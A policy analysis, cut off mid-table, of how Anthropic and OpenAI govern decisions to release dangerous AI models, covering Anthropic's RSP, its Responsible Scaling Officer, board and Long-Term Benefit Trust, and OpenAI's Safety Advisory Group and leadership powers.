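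Anthropic does not allow outside reviewers of its Risk Reports to have a financial interest in the company or a close personal relationship with an employee. No employee with stock could meet that standard, and it would be unreasonable to apply it to an executive. Anthropic could still require the RSO to declare specific conflicts of interest, let a deputy with no role in research approve some decisions, or keep his pay independent of a launch. The RSP contains no such rule. A better arrangement might keep Kaplan as an adviser and give the second approval to an executive who does not lead research, although that person would need some of Kaplan's authority to enforce a refusal.

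### Checks inside the company

Anthropic relies partly on its own staff to notice mistakes. It gives at least 200 employees the complete Risk Report and all staff with regular clearance a minimally redacted version. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance were supposed to get the complete report. Anthropic changed the rule because some information was highly sensitive and the company was growing. Palazzolo, a reporter at The Information, put the workforce at around 3,000 in May, so 200 readers would be about one employee in fifteen.

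A group that size should be able to spot a technical error, and should make it hard for executives to conceal a dispute. Much depends on who they are, since 200 people from the research organization would have a narrower view than a mix of security, policy and safety staff. Anthropic does not say how it selects them.

Employees can report possible breaches of the RSP anonymously or under their own names. They can choose who receives the report, and the options include the RSO and at least one executive outside his reporting line. If the report concerns the RSO's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct any breach it confirms and protect the employee from retaliation. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, substantiated or not, and prompt notice of any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk.

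These arrangements improve on version 2.2, under which anonymous reports went to the RSO and reached a director only if they concerned his conduct. In February 2026 Anthropic issued an updated internal policy with more channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. *Voluntary commitments* also lists an emergency system for harmful uses of Anthropic's services and a general forum for safety concerns. The company also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

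The weak point in the complaints process is that the RSP has no special route for complaints about the chief executive, although he shares every approval with the RSO. Complaints about the RSO go to a board member, but the policy does not require that member to be independent of management. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, sits on the board, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, chairs it. An employee with a complaint about either approver would want to know that it would go to a director other than these two.

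Anthropic also promises regular internal reviews of how it implements the RSP, but does not specify how often or by whom. In October 2024 it published the results of one such review, covering the policy's first year. The company had finished one round of tests three days late and had run others without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It had also changed some test tasks without updating the policy, and had not designed the tests in one area to show the required safety margin. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

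Anthropic deserves credit for publishing such small failures, but it responded partly by relaxing the rules. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the tests worse, and replaced the safety-margin requirement with a looser one. Both changes may have been sensible, but the RSO proposes changes to the policy and is also responsible for complying with it, so someone else should check whether a requirement Anthropic missed was really a bad one.

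### The safeguards of May 2025

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, its stricter set of protections against the theft of a model and its use to make chemical or biological weapons. The protections include classifiers, which are filters that screen exchanges with a model as they happen. Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, but it could not rule this out, so it applied the protections as a precaution. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer had the final say on whether the safeguards were good enough.

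Version 2.2 was only eight days old. It had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that Anthropic no longer had to protect its models against sophisticated insiders or insiders compromised by a state. Previously, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting around a model's restrictions, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to it.

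The argument is plausible, but the timing is awkward. The CEO and the RSO propose changes to the RSP, so the same people proposed loosening the standard and then judged whether Anthropic met it. The board had to approve the change, which was a real check, but a company that sets its own risk tolerance can still loosen it shortly before having to apply it.

The protections also had a large gap. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026), the biological-weapons classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges between contractors and Anthropic's models. The company did not extend the safeguards to this traffic until April 2026, eleven months after introducing them. Contractors are presumably easier to identify and supervise than the general public, so the danger may have been limited. But the RSO is supposed to oversee how the policy is implemented, and neither his approval nor the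 chief executive's ensured that the safeguards covered everyone they should have.

The gap was still open in February, when Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), the first under version 3.0. The report listed classifiers among the company's protections, rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", and concluded that Anthropic's work to date passed a "societal cost-benefit test". In August, Anthropic disclosed the gap and downgraded its February verdict. The blogger thezvi had doubted the value of these reports, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* he changed his mind after reading the August one, which he found both alarming and unusually candid.

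METR found another weakness in the February report. Anthropic had rated the risk from automated research very low, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the section did not adequately support that rating, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers. METR was criticizing the argument, and the risk may still have been very low. But under the RSP, the CEO and the RSO must judge whether an assessment is adequate, and they had accepted one that METR, a well-informed outsider, found inadequate.

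Anthropic raised one risk rating from "very low" to "low" in the August report after security incidents involving its models, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that Amodei announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026. Neither event shows an internal reviewer changing an executive's mind, since incidents prompted the new rating and the chief executive announced the pause himself. There is no public record of Kaplan refusing a release that Amodei wanted.

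### Findings on six of the tests

| Test | Finding | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Documented roles and authority | Partly met | Anthropic says who drafts, criticizes and approves a Risk Report, but not whether the RSO can stop a model alone or who can remove him |
| 2. An executive who owns risk decisions | Met | The CEO and the RSO approve each Risk Report, which has to explain why the benefits justify the risks; the process is less clear for models released between reports |
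| 4. Testing managed separately from development | Unclear | Anthropic does not say in the RSP who manages the testers, and one of the two approvers is its chief science officer |
| 5. Effective challenge | Unclear | Staff criticism reaches the approvers in writing and has changed a report, but no public case shows it changing a release |
| 6. Conflicts of interest countered | Not met in the published policy | Outside reviewers face strict rules on financial and personal ties, but the RSP has none for the CEO or the RSO |
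| 7. Protected reporting channels | Largely met | Staff can report anonymously, go around the RSO and expect protection from retaliation, but a complaint about the CEO has no special route |

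## Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust

The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether a model's risks are acceptable. The board can overrule or dismiss the CEO, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects most of the board. Neither the board nor the LTBT normally takes part in the decision, so their value as a check depends on how early they hear of it and whether they would act against the company's founders.

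### The trust and its members

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a common law trust, hold a single share of Class T stock, which they must use for the trust's stated purpose. The share has no economic value but carries the right to elect and remove certain directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, under which the trustees would choose one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. They can now choose four of seven. In 2024 they had elected only one director, but by late October 2026 they had filled three of their four seats.

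Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Four were in office in October, according to Kahn's *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (2026). Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard astrophysicist. Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014, including when it issued the 2011 guidance on effective challenge.

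None of the four current trustees became known for work in AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, writes that the trust still looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. The first trustees included Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, who could have questioned a safety evaluation in technical detail. The current trustees know a good deal about institutions and evidence, but they would probably need help to spot a test that underestimates what a model can do.

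Sitting trustees select new ones in consultation with the company, according to Anthropic's announcement of an earlier appointment. Trustees serve one-year terms and can be re-elected. When Bernanke joined, Anthropic (2026) said that the trustees hold no equity in the company and are independent of its management and investors. Without equity, they lack the strongest financial reason to favor a launch. They may still be paid, but a fee would compromise them only if the company could use it as leverage.

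### Seven seats on the board

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that before the listing, common stockholders elected two directors, preferred stockholders one and the trust four. The founders' company, which has 50.1% of the votes on general matters, can now fill the three seats the trust does not elect. If the founders cannot form a majority among themselves, their votes are split in the same proportion as those of ordinary stockholders.

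The board had six members and one vacancy in late October:

| Director | Position or background | Who fills the seat |
|---|---|---|
| Daniela Amodei (chair) | Anthropic's president | Stockholders, with the founders holding 50.1% of votes |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic's chief executive | Stockholders, as above |
| Yasmin Razavi | Partner at Spark Capital, an investment firm | Stockholders, as above |
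| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix; lead independent director | The trust |
| Chris Liddell | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors | The trust |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of Novartis, a drug company | The trust |
| Vacant | | The trust |

The trust's majority is weaker than four seats out of seven suggests. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch reporting, describes a special rule for one "designated" director among the trust's four. If the trustees choose someone for that seat, or remove its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can reject the decision and put it to an employee vote. So the trustees can fill three seats on their own, the founders can fill three, and employees may decide the seventh. Mowshowitz likewise concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

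Daniela Amodei, an Anthropic executive, sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq usually expects companies to keep executives off this committee, but it makes an exception for a "controlled company". *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article carried by KSL, explains that Anthropic qualifies because the trust has so much power over its board. The trust's power therefore allows an executive to help decide whether to contest the trust's choice of director.

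Employees might side with either camp. Many presumably own stock and would lose money if a cautious board held back a product, but some may have joined because of the company's safety mission. In November 2023, an employee revolt helped OpenAI's chief executive get his job back four days after the board had fired him (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

The vacancy also matters because it leaves three directors from the trust and three others, who could split evenly. Under the charter in force in early October, the CEO broke ties, so Dario Amodei could have had the deciding vote on a motion to delay one of his own company's releases. That rule may have changed, since loops expected Anthropic to amend the charter again for the listing. The trustees could avoid an even split by filling their fourth board seat.

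The directors the trust elects do not work for it. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, pointed out in 2024 that they owe legal duties to stockholders like any other director. But Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh stockholders' financial interests against the company's public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. They may therefore legally turn down a profitable release for safety reasons, but are not required to.

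### The powers in the Responsible Scaling Policy

The board must approve any change to the RSP. It has to consult the trust first, but it can go ahead if the trustees object. The board approved the February 2026 rewrite, which gave the CEO and the RSO much more discretion. The directors may have examined the company's reasons closely, since some informed outsiders also accepted them. GovAI was rather negative about the rewrite at first but became more positive after studying it.

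Under the RSP, the trust mostly receives information and gives advice. Anthropic promises to brief the trustees regularly on model training, capability tests, safeguards and risk analyses. It also gives the trust and the board its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for improving its protections. The trust and the board normally receive a Risk Report only after it has been approved. The trust can also request an outside review and must approve the choice of reviewers.

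The trust gets an actual vote on a Risk Report in only one situation, and the board's approval is necessary there as well.

### When marginal risk requires approval

A marginal risk analysis is an argument that Anthropic's systems add relatively little danger to the risks that other developers' models would pose anyway. Suppose a rival's model is already on sale and analysts put the yearly chance of an AI-assisted catastrophe at 2%. If Anthropic releases a similar model, the chance rises to 2.1%. Almost anyone would call 2.1% too high, but Anthropic could reply that its release adds only a tenth of a percentage point and that the other 2% would remain if it stayed out of the market.

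The reply may be correct, but every developer can give it, and if they all rely on it, nobody reduces the 2%. That is a good reason to make executives persuade somebody else before they use it.

If Anthropic determines that the industry-wide risk is high and bases its case "partly" on marginal risk, the Risk Report must compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with those of competitors, explain how the comparison affected the assessment, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The board and the trust have to approve the report only if marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision to go ahead. A report could therefore discuss rivals at length and still need only the two executives' approval. GovAI's summary of version 3.0 described the approval rule as covering any decision partly based on marginal risk,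 which would be a considerably stronger safeguard than the current wording.

Anthropic does not specify who decides whether the role is major. The decision presumably falls to the RSO and the CEO, since the RSO interprets the policy and both approve the report. They would therefore decide whether they need anyone else's permission. By contrast, the board or the trust can independently declare a report significantly redacted.

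In a hypothetical dispute, Anthropic has a model that gives dangerous help with biology, and its filters stop most misuse. The draft report gives three grounds for release: the filters, the model's value to medical research, and a rival's product that already provides nearly the same help. A staff reviewer writes that nobody would accept the remaining risk if the rival's product did not exist. The CEO and the RSO reply that the filters and the medical benefits are sufficient and that the rival's product is only background.

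One way to settle the argument would be to delete every reference to the rival and check whether the remaining reasons still justify the release. If they do not, marginal risk played a major role. The RSP contains no such test, so the executives can classify the case as ordinary, approve the report and release the model. The directors may well agree with the reviewer when they read her comment after the release, but the model could already have thousands of users.

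The board could still order a withdrawal under its general authority over the company. The trustees could protest, ask for an outside review or, more slowly, replace directors. The reviewer can also report the classification as a breach of the RSP, and because her complaint concerns the RSO's conduct, at least one board member must receive it. Such a report may be the best safeguard against a misclassified case, but it requires an employee to accuse a founder of misreading his own policy, and nothing in the RSP suspends the release while the company investigates.

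If the executives had called the role major, the report would have needed approval from both the board and the trust, so either could have vetoed it. Anthropic sets no deadline for their answers and has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them. Under the RSP, the trust can stop decisions about models only in marginal-risk cases. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, describes the trust more broadly as able to stop company decisions.

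The approval rule also gives the company a reason to avoid the label, though a weaker one than the old RSP thresholds did. According to GovAI, one of Anthropic's arguments for rewriting the RSP was that reaching those thresholds triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached them. The approval rule also has a gap, because the RSP does not explicitly extend it to the shorter analyses of models released between Risk Reports.

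Anthropic could let the board or the trust declare that marginal risk plays a major role, as it already does for redactions. GovAI suggested a simpler rule that would require the board's approval before Anthropic deploys any model above a certain capability level. Deciding whether a model has reached that level also takes judgment, but the answer would not depend on how executives describe their own reasoning.

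### Who could change the trust

Critics have doubted from the start that the trust could resist the company's stockholders. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that stockholders can apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust on terms Anthropic has not published, and that the company has yet to show that the trustees could do anything stockholders dislike. The trust agreement also gives the right to enforce the trust to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. They could use that right to hold the trustees to the trust's purpose, or to pressure trustees whose decisions cost them money.

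Anthropic has acknowledged a "failsafe" that lets a supermajority of investors amend the arrangement. In its recent filing, it said that related provisions, on what happens if the trust's stock goes away, were meant to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Even if someone who did not share Anthropic's mission obtained the Class T share, directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. Some means of changing the trust is defensible because the trustees choose their own successors, and without it nobody could correct them if they went badly wrong.

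The strength of the defense depends on the size of the supermajority, because 60% of investors would be much easier to assemble than 95%. loops found no provision in the charter that lets other stockholders override the trust. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock requires the trust's consent as well as a supermajority of several classes of stock. loops infers that any override must be in the trust agreement, which is not public. Outsiders can read the charter, the listing documents and the RSP, and they know the trustees' names, but they cannot check the terms on which the trust could lose its power. Anthropic could publish those terms without revealing anything about its models.

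The listing has left the founders better placed to threaten the trust than before. Investors who buy shares on the open market are less of a danger than the critics feared, because they cannot outvote the founders on general matters. The founders include both people who approve Risk Reports. Anthropic describes its co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and they may be, but the trust's main use is as a check in case they are not.

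### Late notice and dependence on the company

Until February 2026, the RSP required notice before deployment, which is stronger oversight than notice after approval. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance in 2023, Anthropic's charter gave the trustees advance notice of certain board actions that could materially affect the business. It is odd that trustees get advance notice of a corporate transaction but are not guaranteed it for a dangerous model.

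Anthropic responds that the trustees get regular briefings, which became a formal requirement in April 2026. A briefing on training and early test results could alert them to a model months before its release. If the briefings are frequent and frank, late notice of the final report does less harm. However, the RSP does not specify how often they must take place, and it requires them for the trust but not for the board.

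The trustees also depend on Anthropic for nearly everything they know about its models. Management prepares the briefings, and the company's experts write the Risk Reports. Each report comes with staff criticism that can show the trustees what to ask about, and they can call for an outside review if they remain unsure. But they will only ask for one if they suspect a problem, and the RSP gives them no technical staff of their own. A permanent adviser who could attend test reviews and talk to the testers without a manager present would cost Anthropic very little.

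### Board oversight, challenge and conflicts of interest

NIST's Playbook suggests that organizations consider board committees for AI risk, and Anthropic has one. Its safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan and Liddell, two directors appointed by the trust who do not work for the company. Narasimhan's drug company experience is relevant because drug companies must satisfy a regulator with trial evidence before selling a product. But the RSP assigns the committee no task, and reports go to "the Board", normally after approval. Anthropic could send each draft report to the two directors on the day it goes to the CEO and the RSO.

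Outside readers of the listing documents disagree about who could stop a release. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, reads the filing as showing who can pause one, and wants investors to ask whether that authority would hold if Anthropic missed a revenue target. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had seen no explicit requirement that executives defer to the board on such a decision. The board could intervene without such a requirement, because it has general authority over management, but executives would then have no duty to ask it first. Anthropic partly meets the test on board oversight (test 3). It has a suitable committee and its board could order a delay, but directors are not guaranteed to see the evidence before an ordinary release.

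It is unclear whether the board and the trust provide effective challenge (test 5). They have more formal influence than any internal reviewer, and the trustees have good incentives, but both bodies are short of people who know frontier models well. Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". So far, there is no public case of either body changing, delaying or stopping a release.

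Anthropic partly meets the test on conflicts of interest (test 6). It bars trustees from holding equity, a stricter rule than any it applies to the executives who approve models. But two of the board's six directors are founders and executives, and a third is a partner at an investment firm.

The trust's independence came into question in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice and a trustee since January 2026, stepped down to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Anthropic did not say in its announcement when it and Cuéllar began discussing the job, or whether he withdrew from trust business during those discussions. Nothing suggests that he was lenient with the company. But a trustee who hopes for a senior post has a reason to stay on good terms with management, even without owning stock. Anthropic could address this by refusing to hire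 trustees for a year or two after they leave the trust.

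## OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and company leadership

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, or one person he designates makes the final decision on a dangerous model. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal committee, first examines the evidence and makes a recommendation, but it has no vote. Anthropic requires two executives to approve a Risk Report. OpenAI's arrangement makes it clearer who is responsible, but outsiders can't easily tell whether anyone can change that person's mind.

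### The version in force

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025, defines the roles. In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The newer document cites Appendix B of the older one for details of who decides on a deployment.

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it would change the Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards during training as well as deployment. It mentioned no change to the SAG or to leadership's powers. Two weeks later, *Path to Astra* still used the framework's existing thresholds to rate a new model. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, OpenAI wrote that it was working on a framework for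 its new practices. No new version of the Preparedness Framework appears to have come out by early December, so version 2 still defines the roles of the SAG and leadership.

### Who sits on the group

OpenAI does not name the SAG's members in the framework, and it describes them in different ways. The framework calls them a "cross-functional group of OpenAI leaders", which could include the head of a product or research division. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of version 2, calls them "internal safety leaders", which would probably exclude both.

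Leadership, meaning the CEO or his designee, appoints the members and the chair. Members serve for one year, and leadership can reappoint them for continuity. The chair's role is also supposed to rotate, but OpenAI sets no fixed term for it. OpenAI also doesn't specify the group's size or what expertise its members need.

The chair makes any final decision the SAG needs. At Larkfield, the invented company, two of the six advisers wanted to delay the release. Under OpenAI's rules, the chair could settle the disagreement and send leadership a single recommendation. OpenAI promises to document the SAG's decision and reasoning, so the argument for delay might well be on record, but the chair has no stated duty to pass it on to leadership. A chief executive might ask different questions if she knew that a third of her advisers disagreed.

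### What the group reviews

OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous AI ability: helping with biological and chemical weapons, enabling cyberattacks, and accelerating AI research. For each, it writes a threat model that explains how the ability could lead to severe harm and sets thresholds called High and Critical. The SAG reviews and approves these threat models before there is an AI model to judge.

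OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a higher bar for severe harm than its newer Frontier Governance Framework. It counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The newer framework's threshold is just over 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A risk could therefore matter under the law and still fall below the level that the SAG mainly exists to examine. OpenAI does use the SAG's recommendations when it justifies accepting risks under the newer framework, though only "as available and appropriate".

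Before deployment, every covered model goes through automated tests. Staff compile the results, with any observations that affect how to read them, into a Capabilities Report for the SAG. The group can determine whether the model has crossed a threshold, and it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study, an attempt by experts to misuse the model, or an evaluation by an outside organization. If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the SAG decides.

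A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model that reaches Critical needs them during development too. A second document, the Safeguards Report, sets out the ways the harm could happen, how well each protection works, the residual risk and the limits of the evidence. The SAG then judges whether the protections "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It can:

- recommend deployment
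- ask for further tests of the safeguards
- find the safeguards inadequate and recommend stronger ones, or different conditions for the release

This list does not include an outright refusal, but a recommendation to wait for safeguards that nobody has built yet would have much the same effect. OpenAI also wants the SAG's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing severe risks, which is understandable in a company that releases models often. But leadership will consider the launch schedule anyway, and a safety committee that considers it first may compromise before anyone asks it to.

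The SAG also considers what other developers have released. If a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. At Anthropic, the board and the trust must approve a Risk Report when this kind of reasoning plays a major role. OpenAI requires no extra approval, but the public acknowledgment would let outsiders see that it had used this reasoning.

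### Leadership's power to accept the risk

The SAG sends all its recommendations to leadership, which can approve or reject them. The CEO or his designee makes "all final decisions", including whether to accept residual risk and whether to deploy. Leadership is also responsible for giving the framework enough resources, such as staff to build missing safeguards. The board can reverse leadership's decisions.

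OpenAI does not restrict whom the CEO may designate, and it does not promise to publish the person's name. The CEO could choose a head of safety or a head of sales, who would probably weigh a doubtful test result quite differently.

Leadership can also decide without the SAG. OpenAI says the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", so it cannot hold up a decision by failing to finish its review. This is a reasonable aim, since the power to delay a release indefinitely would amount to a veto that nobody had given the SAG. But the rule is broader than it needs to be, because leadership could also go ahead when the SAG was ready to advise against it, leaving no recommendation on record. A deadline for the SAG's advice, such as ten working days, would have prevented stalling without making the advice optional.

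OpenAI promises to document the SAG's reasoning, but not leadership's reasons for rejecting a recommendation. Some explanation of leadership's decision should still exist, because OpenAI publishes its reasoning for major deployments and documents why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. However, neither explanation has to mention that the SAG gave different advice.

The framework has a fast-track procedure for severe risks that develop quickly. If staff discovered that users of a released model could get around its biological safeguards, OpenAI could ask the SAG to process a report urgently while the SAG's chair worked with leadership on an immediate response. OpenAI sets no time limit for this review and does not specify who may request it. In the 2023 version, the team that tested the models had that right.

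### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the product combined an existing research tool with one that operates a web browser, and added a terminal for running commands. It could therefore look up technical information and then act on it.

A model reaches the High threshold for biology if it gives novices, people with only a basic technical background, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI wrote that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the agent could do this, but it treated the launch as High as a precaution and activated the safeguards for that level. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent was the first OpenAI product with a High rating for biological risk.

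Under version 2, a decision like this one should go through the following steps:

1. Staff test the agent and send the SAG a Capabilities Report.
2. The SAG weighs the test results and other evidence, and judges whether the agent has crossed the threshold.
3. Because the answer is High, the SAG reviews a Safeguards Report and recommends whether to deploy.
4. The CEO or his designee accepts the residual risk and approves the launch.

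Outsiders can see the result of the second step and the launch that followed the fourth, but not how the SAG and leadership each contributed, because OpenAI announced the rating with the words "We have decided". That announcement is consistent with two different accounts. The SAG may have insisted on High while product managers argued that the evidence was too thin, which would be good evidence of effective challenge. Or the safeguards may have been nearly ready, the rating caused little difficulty and everyone agreed, which would show only that the company was careful.

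OpenAI was being cautious in either case, because Version 2 has no general rule that an uncertain case counts as High, and the company could have waited for firmer evidence. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, praised the choice in *Risky Business* as the kind of precaution other developers should copy. OpenAI then made the same choice for gpt-5-thinking, one of the models in its GPT-5 system. But OpenAI still released both products, so these cases provide little evidence of what happens when the SAG's advice would prevent a launch.

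There appears to be no public case of leadership rejecting the SAG's advice, or of the SAG recommending against a release that leadership wanted. OpenAI lets employees request a summary of a model's test results and the SAG's recommendation, with limits on highly sensitive information. It makes no similar offer to the public.

### What changed between 2023 and 2025

OpenAI (2023) published the first version of the framework, labeled a beta, that December. It already gave leadership the final decision and included the sentence about the filibuster. But it tied the SAG and the testers more closely to the board and made an outside check on the evaluations part of the standard process.

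| Role or procedure | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing the SAG | Leadership, in consultation with the board | Leadership |
| Testing models | A dedicated Preparedness team | No named team |
| Regular reports | Monthly, from the Preparedness team to the SAG, leadership and the board | None specified, apart from the reports on each covered model |
| Receiving the SAG's advice | Leadership, with copies to the board and the Preparedness team | Leadership; employees can request a summary |
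| Outside checks | Independent third parties audit the evaluations | Third parties test models or safeguards if OpenAI thinks a deployment warrants it and suitable testers are available |
| Rehearsing emergencies | Safety drills, at least yearly as a recommendation | Continuous attempts to break the safeguards instead |
| Accepting residual risk | Covered by leadership's general power to decide | Explicitly leadership's responsibility |

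The copy to the Preparedness team was a useful safeguard. Under the 2023 rules, Larkfield's testers would have seen what the advisory group's chair sent to leadership and could have pointed out that the second trial was missing. Under version 2, a tester would have to ask for the summary. She might not think to ask until after the launch, and the summary might not be detailed enough to reveal the omission.

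Version 2 also gave the SAG and leadership more discretion. OpenAI's 2023 rule allowed it to deploy a model only if the model's risk score, after safeguards, was "medium" or lower. In February 2025, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* still described that rule and presented the Preparedness team as part of the company's governance structure. Two months later, OpenAI replaced the rule with a judgment that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

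The technical argument for the change was that OpenAI had measured the score partly by repeating its capability tests on a model with the safeguards switched on, a method it came to regard as flawed. A model that refuses to answer test questions may look harmless even if a determined user could get around the refusals. A separate report on each safeguard should be better evidence. But the people who interpret these reports now have more influence over the outcome, which would have been a good reason to keep the board's role in appointing them.

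The 2025 text is better in some respects. It makes leadership explicitly responsible for residual risk, as GOVERN 2.3 suggests, and states how employees can report violations of the framework. The Frontier Governance Framework has since involved other departments. The general counsel, the chief compliance officer and the head of information security, among others, can propose changes to the newer document, and OpenAI conducts legal and compliance reviews of whether its risk management follows it. These officers are further from model development than the safety staff are, but none has a stated role in approving a model.

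### Do the testers work apart from the developers?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not specify who manages the people who evaluate its models. The best evidence comes from August 2026, when the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team and OpenAI denied it. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a statement to The Next Web in which a spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

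That is fairly close to NIST's suggestion of separate management. If the leaders' teams run the evaluations, the testers answer to an executive whose job is safety, and the head of a training team could not quietly drop a result, as the one at Larkfield did. But OpenAI does not specify in its framework whom the head of safety reports to, or whether her staff can send the SAG a finding that a more senior executive dislikes. OpenAI could also easily reverse this arrangement, since the framework does not require it.

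A possible overlap between the SAG and the safety teams may matter more. If the SAG consists of safety leaders, its members probably run some of the teams that test models and build safeguards, and would be judging their own departments' work. A manager whose engineers have spent six months on a filter has a motive to believe it works, even if she has no stake in the product's sales. The framework also makes the SAG responsible for overseeing compliance with the framework, in partnership with the leader of the safety organization, so the same people may produce the evidence, assess it and check that everyone followed the procedure.

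Excluding Safety Advisory Group (SAG) members entirely from reviews of their own teams' work would be a mistake, because few other people at OpenAI could understand the evidence as well. OpenAI could instead follow the 2011 bank guidance on independent review and let a member present her own team's report while the others make the recommendation. The SAG may also seek opinions from independent experts, which would help most with safeguards its own members built, but it decides whether and when to do so.

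### Can leadership's appointees challenge leadership?

Leadership chooses the SAG's members, can replace them after a year, can reject their advice and can decide without them. On this view, the SAG is only as independent as the CEO wants it to be. If a member opposed two launches, leadership could choose not to renew her term, without having to dismiss her or give a reason, and her colleagues would notice.

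NIST's Govern function calls for executives to take responsibility for decisions about AI risk. Advisers appointed by executives can still give unwelcome advice, as company lawyers and finance chiefs are often willing to do.

This reply justifies leadership's final say, but not the rest of the arrangement. GOVERN 2.3 does not suggest that executives should control the membership of the group that questions them or be free to skip its review. Without giving the SAG a veto, OpenAI could keep the CEO as the decider, consult the board on appointments as it did in 2023, and send the board every recommendation that leadership rejects, with the reasons.

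Under the bank guidance, effective challenge requires competence, incentives and influence. The SAG is probably competent if it consists of senior safety staff. Its incentives are weaker because its members' terms are short. Influence is the hardest to judge because it depends on support from above and a record of changed decisions. OpenAI's repeated choice of the High rating suggests that its leaders listen to arguments for caution, but the SAG's rules would not protect its influence if the chief executive stopped listening. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has a stronger formal position, because a Risk Report apparently needs his approval as well as the CEO's.

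### Commercial pressure and staff complaints

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not require SAG members or the deciding executive to declare a conflict of interest or step aside, and it does not separate their pay from a launch. OpenAI acknowledged the problem in the 2023 version, where it said it wanted its safety drills to include ways to stress-test the organization "against the pressures of our business or our culture". In version 2, it gave the drills a lower priority and turned to continuous attempts to break its safeguards. Those attempts can find a flaw in a safeguard, but they cannot show whether executives would cancel a profitable release because of it.

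A separate Raising Concerns Policy lets any employee report a possible violation of the framework or a concern about how OpenAI is carrying it out. OpenAI promises to track reports, investigate them appropriately and take proportionate corrective action if it confirms a violation. The summaries that employees can request make this channel more useful, because a tester could use one to find and report that the SAG received an incomplete result.

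The framework has fewer details than Anthropic's RSP. It leaves anonymity, the choice of recipient and protection from retaliation to the separate policy, and it has no special route for complaints about the SAG's chair or the CEO. Such a route would be especially useful at OpenAI because one person holds so many of the powers. An employee might be seriously concerned that leadership approved a model without consulting the SAG, but the framework allows this, so she couldn't report it as a violation.

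### Findings on OpenAI's executives and advisers

| Test | Finding | Reason |
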